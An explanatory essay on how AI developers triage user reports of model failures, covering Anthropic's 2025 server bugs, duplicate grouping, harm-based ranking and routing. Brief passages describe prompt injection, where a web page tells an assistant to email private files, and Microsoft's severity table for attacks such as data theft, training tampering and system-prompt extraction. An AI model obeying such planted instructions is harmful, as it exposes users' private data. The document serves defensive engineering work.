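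In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it was hard to tell the first reports from the normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It eventually found three server bugs that had overlapped in time.

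| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some use of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| What happened | Requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Servers gave high probabilities to very unlikely tokens | Servers sometimes dropped the most probable token |
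| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | No figure | No figure |
| First fix | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |

The corrupted output was the easiest to recognize. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The routing error was much less obvious. Some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more there, and the worst hour came two days later.

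The error affected users unevenly. Once one of the wrong servers had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-up messages too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A programmer using Claude directly could have problems all week while a colleague using the same model through Google noticed none, and both would be reporting accurately.

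This also means that tries in the same conversation are not independent. At a rate of 0.8%, an engineer would have needed 373 separate requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the answer might still have looked fine. At 16%, 18 separate requests would have been enough. If the engineer had sent all 373 messages in one conversation, most would probably have gone to the same kind of server, so they would have been little more useful than a single try.

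The compiler bug had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software on these chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when randomness was turned off. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different most probable tokens. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they had dealt with the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut gave completely wrong results.

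Whether this bug appeared depended on things that shouldn't have mattered, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic wrote a short program that triggered the bug and sent it to the compiler's engineers, but the program gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Someone checking a user's report on the wrong machine, or with debugging tools on, could easily have concluded that the user was mistaken.

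Anthropic's tests missed all this for weeks. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company wrote, "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting." This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that checks only the final result. Anthropic also thought it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a real decline.

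The company limited the reading of unreported conversations to protect users' privacy. This made the work harder, because engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

Anthropic also lacked a good way to connect reports with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day a change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but staff didn't immediately link the two. The change was routine, and some of the complaints came from the other two bugs.

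After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also planned to run quality tests continuously on the servers that real users reach. The continuous tests probably matter more for an error like the first one, because a test that always goes to the right servers can't detect that some users' requests are going to the wrong ones. For the corrupted output, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

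### Reports that nobody can reproduce

Software developers have long had trouble with reports like these. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) examined 576 Firefox and Eclipse bug reports that developers couldn't reproduce, and identified 11 factors that might explain why. It also studied how 13 professional developers handle such reports. The developers either closed them or asked for more information, which led to long deliberations and unproductive manual searches.

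When an engineer can't reproduce a language model's failure, asking the user for more detail may not help, because a user who got one strange answer may have nothing more to tell. Closing the report isn't a very good choice either, because a closed report is easy to overlook when a similar one arrives a month later. It is better to keep a credible report open. A report is usually credible if it includes the full conversation, describes a specific change, or compares several attempts. The engineer should record how many times they tried to reproduce the failure and under what conditions, so that nobody later mistakes ten tries without a failure for proof that it doesn't exist.

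The next step is to add logging that would explain the failure if it happened again. For the coding assistant, the developer could save each summary along with the instructions it replaced. For a suspected server problem, the developer could record each request's batch size and the servers that handled it. Much of this information reveals nothing about what the user wrote, so the developer can collect it without reading more conversations.

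Then the team waits for matching reports. This worked for the compiler bug. Anthropic first saw the effects in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that matched the bug, and undid the change there on September 12. Despite a long investigation, it never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but it undid the change there as a precaution. That was sensible, because the bug was real on another model and going back to the older code had little downside.

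Like an absence of reports, a run of tries without the failure is often weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a report describes a real failure that occurs in 2% of tries. Ten tries without the failure lower that chance only to about 17%, while 149 lower it to about 1%. Both figures assume that the tries matched the user's conditions. If the user's requests went to different servers from the staff's, even 149 tries may provide almost no evidence against the report.

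Some complaints are noise, and investigating all of them would take a lot of staff time. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that the company had found no widespread issues and had not changed the model or the software that runs it, and he asked users to send anything "specific or replicable" through the thumbs-down button. Anthropic had also denied similar complaints that April, and some users later said performance had returned to normal.

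The 2024 complaints may well have been mistaken, but the early complaints in August 2025 also looked like normal variation, and some of those users were right. A search for widespread issues could easily miss a problem that affects 0.8% of requests. Asking for specific examples was the right response in 2024, as long as someone tested the examples users sent.

A rough calculation can help a team decide how long to spend trying to reproduce a failure. Suppose a full investigation takes an engineer three days and would find the failure if it is real. If missing the failure would do as much harm as losing 100 days of work, the investigation is worthwhile when the chance that the failure is real exceeds 3%. If the worst result is an ugly table, and missing it would do as much harm as losing five days, the chance has to exceed 60%. These figures are guesses, but they show why a possible wrong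 dose deserves a long search even if the first few hundred tries don't reproduce it, while a possible formatting loop can wait for more reports.

Automated replays take so little effort that the team can run them on nearly every credible report and save its engineers for dangerous failures and those that more users are starting to report. The team also needs a rule for closing unresolved reports. For a minor failure, three months without a matching report might be enough, if logging was working and users could still send reports. For a dangerous failure, the team should keep the conversation's essential conditions as a test and run it on the next model before closing the report.

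## Grouping reports of the same failure

An engineer who keeps a report open and waits for a matching one has to recognize the match. This is hard because two people may describe the same failure in completely different words, and a popular product can get thousands of reports a week. Microsoft had this problem with crashes in the late 1990s and solved much of it, because a crashing program leaves a record of where it stopped.

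### How Microsoft sorts crashes

Windows Error Reporting, the system Glerum and colleagues describe, groups reports that probably come from the same bug into a "bucket". Ideally, each bucket would contain all the reports of one bug and no others.

The user's computer does the first sorting by combining details of the crash, such as the program's version and the position of the failing instruction, into a label. Reports with the same label go into the same bucket. In more than 90% of cases, the computer sends only the label because Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket. In a sample of 300 million reports, these labels produced 25 million buckets, and the position of the instruction accounted for 68% of them.

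If the report includes a memory dump, a server sorts the report again using about 500 rules. Some rules split buckets. For example, many programs crash inside a common function that copies memory, but the fault nearly always lies in the code that called it. The server therefore scores each function in the chain that led to the crash from 0 to 5 for how likely it is to be at fault, always giving the copying function 0, and attributes the crash to the most recent function with the highest score. Other rules merge buckets. Microsoft Office, for instance, gives each internal check a permanent tag, so all failures of one check stay together even after programmers move the code.

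Microsoft developed these rules from experience and was still adding about one a week in 2009. To see how well the rules worked, Glerum and colleagues looked at reports from a test version of Office 2010 that 9,000 employees had installed. They counted a report as misplaced if its bug already had a different main bucket. They also counted it as misplaced if it was alone in its bucket, because they had learned that real bugs always occur more than once.

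| Program | Total misplaced | In a second bucket | Alone in a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Word | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

These totals are upper bounds on this kind of error, since a few of the lone reports may have been real one-time events. The opposite error, putting different bugs in one bucket, was much rarer. When Microsoft improved its rules and re-sorted old crashes of the Windows core, it moved less than 4% of any month's reports to a different bucket.

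In the Office test, fewer than 0.25% of the buckets held a quarter of all reports, while the last quarter was spread over 88% to 93% of the buckets. Some of those nearly empty buckets presumably held reports of common bugs that the rules had split across several buckets.

### Finding duplicates by their wording

Reports that people write have no such label, so researchers tried comparing the reports' wording. Runeson, Alexandersson and Nyholm (2007), in *Detection of duplicate defect reports using natural language processing*, tested this at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and estimated that the method could find about two thirds of duplicates. Their prototype found about 40%, according to Borg, Runeson and colleagues (2014), in *A Replicated Study on Duplicate Detection*, and would have saved about 20 hours of sorting per 1,000 reports.

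Programs of this kind give more weight to words that are rare in other reports. A common formula is:

weight of a word = times it appears in the report × log(number of reports / number of reports that contain it)

Two reports are similar if they share words with high weights. "Firefox" has a very low weight in a collection of Firefox bug reports, because nearly every report contains it.

Borg and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary search engine on 20,175 Android reports. Its top ten suggestions included only 13.8% of the duplicates. Much of the drop probably came from a stricter way of counting. In earlier studies, a tool had to find one original for each duplicate, but in this one it had to find every other report of the same bug. For 160 reports, there were 20 or more duplicates, which can't all fit in a list of ten. Comparing such tools therefore requires knowing how each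 study counted duplicates.

Searching only reports filed within 60 days of each other had helped at Sony Ericsson, but it didn't help in the later Android study, where more than a quarter of the duplicates were over 200 days apart. A time limit would be an especially bad idea for language models, because some failures disappear for months and return in a later model.

Comparing only the wording of reports misses many duplicates. Two Firefox users described the same failure differently: one complained that after closing the browser "the process is still running", and the other that it "doesn't always exit after closing all windows". In *An Approach to Detecting Duplicate Bug Reports*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared which parts of the program had run during each failure. Comparing text alone found 43% to 72% of Firefox duplicates, depending on how many possible matches were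 listed, and adding the record of what had run raised this to 67% to 93%.

But the record could also be misleading. In one case, two users got the same error message on different websites. Different parts of the browser had run, so the message was the better clue. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to this record is the conversation, including any tools the model used. It makes sense to compare both the conversations and the users' complaints.

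### What duplicates add

Many software projects close duplicate bug reports as soon as they find them and ignore their contents. In *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008) measured how much information is lost this way. They merged 16,511 bug reports from the programming tool Eclipse with their 27,838 duplicates.

| Average per bug | Main report alone | With duplicates |
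|---|---|---|
| Different people reporting | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| Operating systems named | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Stack traces | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Screenshots | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only about 0.28 of the 0.92 extra stack traces per bug pointed to places in the code that the main report hadn't. The duplicates still helped software predict who should fix a bug. When the researchers trained a program on the main reports alone, the right developer was among its top five predictions 51% of the time, compared with 56% when they added the duplicates.

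Duplicates may be even more useful for a language model's failures, because they show the same failure under different conditions without extra testing. If one user sees a failure in German on a phone and another sees it in English on a laptop, the engineer knows that neither the language nor the device is essential. A developer should therefore merge duplicates but keep the details of each report.

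The number of reports in a group can differ from the number of people affected, so a group should record the number of reports and the number of different users separately. One Eclipse user, probably a tester with a script, filed 40 reports of the same bug in a minute. Another 521 duplicates probably came from people clicking the submit button more than once, and some users filed a bug again because nobody had fixed it. By contrast, 33 different people reported one memory problem over almost 900 days.

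### Why a model's failures have no natural label

When a model ignores an instruction, there is no failing line of code to label the report with. Microsoft had a similar problem with programs that froze. Windows XP couldn't record which part of a frozen program was responsible, so every freeze in one version of a program went into the same bucket. Sorting chatbot reports only by product and version would produce equally useless groups.

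The symptoms don't identify the cause either. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, 2026) studied GitHub reports of problems running or adapting three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. They started with 5,302 issues (GitHub's name for reports and requests) filed before April 23, 2025. They searched these for 14 words such as "error", "crash" and "slow", which left 2,176. Two researchers read those and kept 1,180, then examined the full discussions and confirmed 705 failures.

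Two people independently labeled the symptom and cause of each failure, and their agreement was above 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The causes below are the most common for wrong output, which includes nonsense, repetition and ignored instructions.

| Cause | Crash | Wrong output | Freeze | Slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software or system | 149 | 67 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong settings | 72 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
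| Errors in converting text to or from tokens | 10 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed or imprecise numbers | 31 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults in the model's own code | 25 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 144 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 19 | 16 |

No single cause accounts for as much as a third of the wrong output, and incompatible software produced all four kinds of symptom. The symptom still narrows the search for a cause somewhat, since errors in converting text were much more likely to produce wrong output than a crash.

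These people ran the models on their own machines, which is why crashes make up 61% of the total. Someone using a hosted chatbot would rarely see most of them. The word search may also have exaggerated the share of crashes. A crash report nearly always contains a word like "error", but someone who writes that the model keeps answering in Chinese may use none of the 14 words. Nobody read the 3,126 issues that the search removed. The researchers excluded only duplicates that someone had already linked, so the 705 may include several reports of the same failure.

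Grouping reports can be confusing even for a single product, as a set of bugs in Claude Code shows. Users can name a session and later resume it from a menu. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude produced at a user's request, describes at least 12 issues with names and resuming. Some users said that names disappeared, others that resuming a session overwrote its name, and others that they couldn't find a session by name. One user traced the missing names to the menu, which read only the last 64 kilobytes of a session's file, so a name no longer appeared after a few more exchanges. But another report listed three separate causes for trouble with resuming, so the 12 issues came from more than one bug but fewer than 12.

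### Grouping by symptom, condition or cause

The sensible way to group reports depends on how much the team knows.

| Group by | Example | When to use it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The assistant edits files it was told to leave alone | When reports first arrive | Mixing several causes |
| Triggering condition | Instructions disappear after the app summarizes a session | After reproducing some of the reports | Mistaking a coincidence for a condition |
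| Cause | The summary leaves out standing instructions | After a change has removed the failure | Closing reports that only seem related |

New reports usually describe only a symptom, so a team has to group them by symptom at first. The symptom should be specific enough for an engineer to test, such as "gives an adult dose for a child". "Wrong answers" is too broad because it would cover a large share of complaints.

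Grouping by condition can connect reports that look unrelated. In the invented case of the coding assistant that rewrote tests, other users might complain that it switched programming languages or renamed a function. If these failures also happened right after a summary, they probably belong together. Microsoft once received many crash reports in which its own event-tracing code seemed to be at fault. It then found that 96% of the affected computers ran the same driver from another company, a far larger share than in other crash reports. That company found the bug in its driver.

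Each group of reports needs to be compared with reports overall. If 80% of the reports in a group come from the phone app, the app is worth investigating when only 30% of all reports come from it, but the high share may mean nothing when 78% of all reports do.

Grouping reports by cause is the most useful for a fix, because the team can then see which users to notify and which conversations to retest. But guessing the cause early is risky. During the Claude server problems of 2025, a group called "the model got worse" would have contained reports of three different bugs, and an engineer who found one bug might have thought it explained the whole group.

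It is therefore better to keep the original groups and add links to causes as the team finds them. A group can be linked to several causes, and different groups can share a cause. If an explanation turns out to be wrong, the team can remove the link without sorting the reports again.

### A grouping pipeline

Language models make it practical to group large numbers of written reports. OpenAI's judges, for example, also cluster failures that nobody reported. The following process should work for user reports, though the details depend on the product.

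1. **Strip personal data.** Software replaces names, addresses and account details with consistent substitutes, taking care not to remove the failure itself. It keeps the date, product, model version and language in separate fields, along with a code that shows which reports come from the same user.

2. **Summarize each report in a fixed form.** A model fills in what the user wanted, what the assistant did, why that was wrong, and what happened just before. It quotes the message where the failure occurred and writes "unknown" where the report gives no answer. It should not guess the cause. A fixed form matters because free descriptions rarely match, as Li and colleagues found with complaints on Reddit.

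3. **Embed the summaries.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, which makes it possible to match summaries that share few words. The team should embed what went wrong separately from the topic. Otherwise, an invented citation about ibuprofen may end up closer to a wrong dose of ibuprofen than to an invented citation about tax law.

4. **Cluster them.** Software groups summaries whose embeddings are close. The model version should not be part of the grouping, because a failure that returns in a new model would then look like a new failure. At this stage it is fine for the groups to be too broad, since the next step can split them.

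5. **Compare close pairs.** A capable model reads two reports together and decides whether they describe the same failure. Comparing all pairs would take too much computing, since 10,000 reports make almost 50 million pairs. Comparing each report with its ten nearest neighbors takes at most 100,000 comparisons.

6. **Have a person check samples.** The person reads some pairs that the software put together and some close pairs that it kept apart. They also write a short rule for each important cluster, saying what belongs in it and what doesn't.

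In the fifth step, the model should have more choices than yes or no. Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector*, a tool for GitHub projects, posts one notice for a strong duplicate and a milder one for issues that are "highly related" but distinct. The second category is useful for different failures that may share a cause. A good way to judge whether two reports describe the same failure is to ask whether one short test could detect both.

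A cluster can include unrelated reports even when each comparison looks correct, because report A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C have little in common. Bettenburg and colleagues found chains of up to five links among Eclipse bug reports, where developers had marked one report as a duplicate of a second, the second as a duplicate of a third, and so on. To keep unrelated reports out of a cluster, the model should compare each new report with the cluster's written rule as well as with its nearest neighbor.

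### What grouping errors cost

Two numbers describe how well a method groups reports. Both count pairs of reports:

precision = correct pairs placed together / all pairs placed together

recall = correct pairs placed together / all pairs that belong together

Over-merging, which puts different failures in one cluster, lowers precision. Over-splitting, which divides one failure among several clusters, lowers recall.

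Suppose ten users report bad answers to questions about medicine. In six cases the assistant refused to give an ordinary dose, and in four it gave a dangerous one. The six refusals form 15 pairs of reports and the four dangerous doses form six, so in 21 pairs both reports describe the same failure.

| Grouping | Pairs placed together | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in one cluster | 45 | 21 | 47% | 100% |
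| Five clusters of two, each correct | 5 | 5 | 100% | 24% |
| One wrong dose among the refusals | 24 | 18 | 75% | 86% |

If all ten reports are in one cluster, an engineer who reads three at random has a 17% chance of seeing only refusals. They might then make the assistant more willing to give doses, which would make the wrong-dose failure worse, and close the cluster. This risk is higher when one failure is much more common. In a cluster of 60 refusals and four wrong doses, the chance is 82%.

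Splitting reports of the same failure into separate clusters mostly wastes time and hides how common the failure is. If a team splits ten reports of two failures into five clusters of two, five engineers might each spend a day investigating a cluster, even though there are only two failures. If the team investigates only clusters with at least three reports, it will investigate neither failure.

Splitting one failure across several clusters is usually easier to repair than merging different failures. Someone who notices the resemblance can join the clusters, but people may never notice a rare failure inside a large cluster. Glerum and colleagues were less worried about merging two bugs by mistake, because they expected reports of the second bug to keep coming and stand out after programmers fixed the first. This works for a common failure if users can still send reports and the team keeps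 counting them. But if the failure may be a wrong dose, more people could get one while the team waits for more reports. It makes sense to merge reports of minor failures fairly freely and to have a person approve any merger that involves a dangerous one.

The overall figures can also look good when a method does badly on small clusters. A cluster of 100 reports contains 4,950 pairs, while a cluster of five contains only ten. If a method gets one cluster of 100 right and completely breaks up ten clusters of five, its recall is still 98%. A team should therefore also check what share of the small clusters the method kept intact.

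To estimate precision, a person can check a random sample of the pairs of reports that the software grouped together. If 180 of 200 pairs are correct, precision is probably between 85% and 94%. Recall is harder to estimate because two reports picked at random almost never describe the same failure. One way is to pick 50 reports, search thoroughly for all others that describe the same failures, and count how many of those the software had found.

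### When trackers close duplicates automatically

The public trackers for Codex and Claude Code both use models to find duplicates, but they do different things with the results.

OpenAI's *Issue Deduplicator* runs when someone opens a new issue about Codex. An early version gave GPT-5 the 1,000 newest issues and asked for up to five that described the same underlying problem as the new one, or fewer if unsure. Software then posted the list and asked the author to close the new issue if it was a duplicate. At 100 issues a day, the newest 1,000 go back only ten days, so this version would have missed older duplicates. OpenAI later added a second search, limited to active issues, for when the broader search fails.

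Anthropic's system goes further by closing issues. According to azkore, a Claude model checks each new issue and posts a comment listing possible duplicates. Three days later, a program closes the issue unless its author has given that comment a thumbs-down. Seven days after that, another program locks the issue so nobody can add to it. By March 14, 2026, Anthropic had closed 10,069 issues with the "duplicate" label, more than a third of all closed issues, and the tracker was receiving about 2,000 new ones a week.

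At that volume, some automation is unavoidable. The 2,176 issues that Yu and colleagues read by hand would be about one week's work. But azkore points out that the rules can work badly together. The program closes a report as a duplicate of one whose failure nobody has fixed, then locks the closed report. The failure continues, so the user files a new report. The model matches it to the locked one, and the program closes it too. The comments and votes that might have attracted an engineer are scattered across many closed issues.

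This seems to have partly happened with the session names. Anthropic's tracker closed four of the 12 issues as duplicates, and no known member of staff had commented on any of the 12. One employee did reply to a broader issue about lost session history and promised to raise the reports with the team. The analysis covers only public activity, so Anthropic may have been working on the bugs internally.

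Other users have complained about a separate rule that closes issues for inactivity. gentic.news' *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes one who wrote that the bot "closes everything with no oversight". Anthropic has made the process somewhat clearer by adding a comment when its software labels an issue as inactive or invalid, which explains what the author needs to do and how long they have. Previously, the author saw only the label and then, days later, a closing message.

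None of this shows how often reports are wrongly closed as duplicates. If 5% of the duplicate closures were mistaken, that would be about 500 reports, and some of them might be the only report of a failure. When a report's author doesn't respond within three days, that is weak evidence that the match was right, because the time is short and some people don't read automatic comments. Anthropic could measure the error rate by having someone check a few hundred reports that were closed as duplicates.

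*How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* describes how the team behind Next.js, a tool for building websites, had an AI agent research old issues while maintainers decided what to do with them. The maintainers closed 1,462 issues, of which 278 (19%) were duplicates and 543 (37%) were already fixed. Anyone who had opened or commented on a closed issue could reopen it within 14 days by giving a reason, which also gave the team a way to check its decisions.

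Developers can also catch duplicates before they are filed. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a preview feature, available since June 2026, that shows up to three possible matches while the user is still writing. The user knows better than any model whether a match is right. But if the user sees a match and leaves without filing a report, the developer loses the details and doesn't learn that another person is affected. The form should let the user add their case to the existing report.

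A developer that closes duplicates automatically should close one only if the main report is still open, and only after adding the new details and the user to that report. If a user says the match is wrong, a person should decide whether it is. The main report should stay unlocked until the team has fixed the failure and tested the fix, so that people can say whether it still happens to them.

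## Ranking failures and sending them to the right team

After grouping its reports, a team usually has more failures than it can fix. Ranking them by number of reports is simple but works badly. Counts partly reflect how noticeable a failure is and how much publicity it gets, and an old failure keeps collecting reports as long as it stays open. Counts also don't measure harm, so twenty complaints about an ugly table rank above one from a person who lost a year of research data. A sudden rise in reports is still worth attention, because something may have changed.

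### Estimating the harm

A better ranking starts from the harm that each failure is likely to do. The estimate has five parts:

- **Harm per occurrence (h):** the average harm if nobody catches or repairs it.
- **Occurrences (n):** the number per week, from a measured failure rate or, if there is none, from reports corrected for who notices and who reports.
- **Detection (d):** the chance that the user notices in time to avoid the harm.
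- **Reversibility (r):** the share of the remaining harm that someone can undo.
- **Confidence (c):** the chance that the failure is real and works as described.

expected harm per week = c × n × h × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

This example adds a third invented failure to the formatting loop and the wrong dose. One user has reported that the assistant encouraged them to hurt themselves, and engineers haven't been able to reproduce it. On the scale, a wasted minute counts for one point, an injury that needs treatment for 1,000 and a death for 100,000. These values are arbitrary, and each developer has to choose its own.

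| | Formatting loop | Wrong dose | Encouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 180 | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Occurrences per week | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3 |
| Average harm | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of noticing in time | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Reversible share | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Expected harm per week | 10,000 | 30,400 | 300 |
| Rank by reports | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank by expected harm | 2 | 1 | 3 |

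Most users notice the loop, but only after it has wasted a minute of their time. In this example, we assume that one in 100 wrong doses leads to an injury, so a wrong dose averages ten points. It moves to first place even though it produced only five reports.

The third failure still ranks last, which is clearly wrong. A possible death shouldn't rank below a formatting problem just because the formatting problem wastes a lot of time in total. The third failure's score of 300 points is also the product of several guesses. If the failure is certain to be real and occurs 100 times a week instead of three, its expected harm is 100,000 points.

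The team therefore needs a severity floor, a minimum priority for any failure that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, or cause another grave, permanent loss. In this example, the floor would put both the wrong dose and the self-harm failure ahead of the loop, and a person would review each the day it came in. The criteria have to be fairly narrow, because one can imagine almost any failure leading to a death, and staff will stop taking the urgent label seriously if half the list has it. A reasonable test is whether the harm could follow directly from what the assistant wrote or did.

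It makes sense to record the five parts separately and show them next to the total. If one wrong dose in 400 led to an injury, instead of one in 100, the dosing failure's expected harm would be 7,600 and it would rank below the loop. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that the ranking depends on an injury rate nobody has measured. Confidence also needs separate treatment, because low confidence is a good reason to delay an expensive repair but not an investigation, which is how the team becomes more confident.

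The last factor to consider in the ranking is how much effort each fix takes. If the loop takes a day to fix and the wrong dose takes a month of retraining, fixing the loop first may do more good overall. But before that, someone should add a temporary safeguard against the wrong dose, such as having the assistant look up every dose in a reference database.

### What published severity scales cover

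Companies have published scales for ranking security flaws in AI systems, which are a narrower group of problems. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues wrote a guide to triaging them at Microsoft in 2019, and the company announced a new classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). These are some of the ratings that Microsoft gives:

| What an attacker can do | Severity |
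|---|---|
| Use hidden instructions to take another user's data, with no action by that user | Critical |
| The same, but only if the user clicks something | Important |
| Tamper with the training of a model whose output other users see | Critical |
| Tamper with the training of a model whose output only the attacker sees | Low |
| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
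| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |
| Influence what the model writes, without further access | Content-related issue |

The scale Microsoft uses to rate flaws is useful because each rating depends on specific facts, such as whether the victim had to click something, so two people using it should usually agree. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

But every row in the table involves an attacker. The table doesn't cover a model that gives an ordinary user the wrong dose or deletes files by mistake. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, under its principles for responsible AI, even when an attacker got the model to write it. The ratings also don't account for how often a problem occurs or whether the victim would notice it. A team that used only this scale would give high priority to an attack that had never happened but couldn't rate a failure that injured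 people every week.

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks on June 30, 2026, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

European regulators start from the harm instead. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents, which the law firm Hunton summarizes in *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, lists wrong classifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as possible incidents, none of which requires an attacker. A developer could base its own scale on such harms and keep Microsoft's ratings for actual attacks.

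Scales based on a developer's rules for its model can also understate the damage a failure does. The spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data was only a minor violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. The team should rate the damage as well as the violation.

### Leaving some failures unfixed

Software developers learned long ago that fixing every known fault can be a mistake. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Adams studied how often faults in IBM's software caused problems for customers. IBM had to decide when customers should install fixes for faults they hadn't yet run into (preventive service) and when they should wait until a fault had caused trouble (corrective service).

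Adams modeled each fault as causing problems at random, at its own rate. A small number of faults caused most of the problems, and customers tended to find these faults early in a product's life. About a third of the faults would each cause a problem only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Fixes also introduced errors, so removing a fault that would almost never cause trouble could do more harm than good. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service came from removing the few faults that caused frequent problems. For most faults discovered after the software had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off waiting to fix the fault until it caused a problem.

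The same argument applies to language models, perhaps more strongly, because a small change can affect every conversation. Suppose a failure occurs four times a year and does ten points of harm each time, for a total of 40 points a year. A new line in the system prompt would prevent it, but has a 2% chance of making one conversation in 10,000 slightly worse, doing one point of harm in each. With 52 million conversations a year, the expected harm from the new line is 104 points a year. The developer should leave the system prompt alone and keep a test for the failure in case it becomes more common.

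The argument fails when a single occurrence could be catastrophic. If each of the four occurrences did 10,000 points of harm, the fix would prevent 40,000 points at the same expected cost of 104. Corrective service also assumes the customer can recover from the first problem, which isn't possible after a death or a leaked medical record.

Rare failures in AI models may not stay rare. A fault in IBM's software appeared when a customer happened to do something unusual, but someone who discovers how to make a model misbehave can post the method online. The failure rate can also jump when a developer gives the model a new tool. Even by Adams's measure, a fault that causes one problem in 5,000 years of use would appear about twice a year among 10,000 machines running all the time.

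### Routing reports to teams

Each report needs an owner as well as a priority. The cause is often unknown at this stage, so staff have to route the report by what it describes and reassign it later if necessary.

| Team | What it handles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Behavior that appears across products and settings | The model flatters users in every app |
| Product engineering | Problems with the harness, system prompt, tools or servers | A summary drops the user's instructions |
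| Security | Attacks on users, data or systems | A web page tells the assistant to email private files |
| Abuse response | People using the model to harm others | Someone uses it to write scam messages |
| Crisis support | A person who may be in immediate danger | A user reports a bad answer and mentions a suicide plan |
| Legal | Possible reporting duties, lawsuits and orders to keep evidence | A family says that an answer led to a death |

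Some reports need several teams. If instructions on a web page trick the assistant into emailing private files, security has to find out who was affected, product engineering can make the assistant ask before it sends anything, and model training can teach the model to ignore such instructions. One person should still own the report, because otherwise each team may assume that another is handling the part it can't fix.

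The person who sent the report may need help before anyone investigates the failure. Someone who mentions a suicide plan should hear quickly from a person trained to respond, even if the complaint turns out to be mistaken. The grouping software should check for such messages as soon as they arrive, because staff may not read an individual report for weeks after it joins a cluster of 300 others.

Security and abuse response are easy to confuse because both deal with people who mean harm. The user is typically the victim in a security case, and the developer needs to protect the account and its data, whereas a user who is reported for abuse may be causing the harm, and the developer may need to suspend the account. Sending the scam example only to model training might improve the next model's refusal while leaving the scammer free to continue the scam.

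A team that receives a report by mistake should return it with a reason, and the person in charge of triage should find it another owner the same day. Repeated returns often mean that nobody owns that kind of failure. Microsoft reviews content separately, which could leave such a gap if the security team closed a report as "content" without passing it on. For serious failures, the sender should stay responsible until the receiving team accepts the report.

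### Acting on a single report

Some reports are worth acting on before anyone has confirmed them. Suppose one user complains that an assistant's new email feature sent a private file to a stranger. If the feature were turned off for a day, 20,000 people would lose about a minute each, which counts as 20,000 points of harm. If the report is right, leaving the feature on for that day would do about 400,000 points of harm. Turning it off is worthwhile if the report has more than a 5% chance of being right.

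A single report deserves more weight if it includes the full conversation, fits a recent change or describes irreversible harm. How much evidence staff need also depends on what they plan to do. Saving the logs and writing to the user take little effort, so staff can do both for any serious report, even a doubtful one. Undoing a recent change is often easy too. Anthropic, for example, undid a server change for Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the suspected bug on that model. Retraining a model because of one unconfirmed report would rarely make sense.

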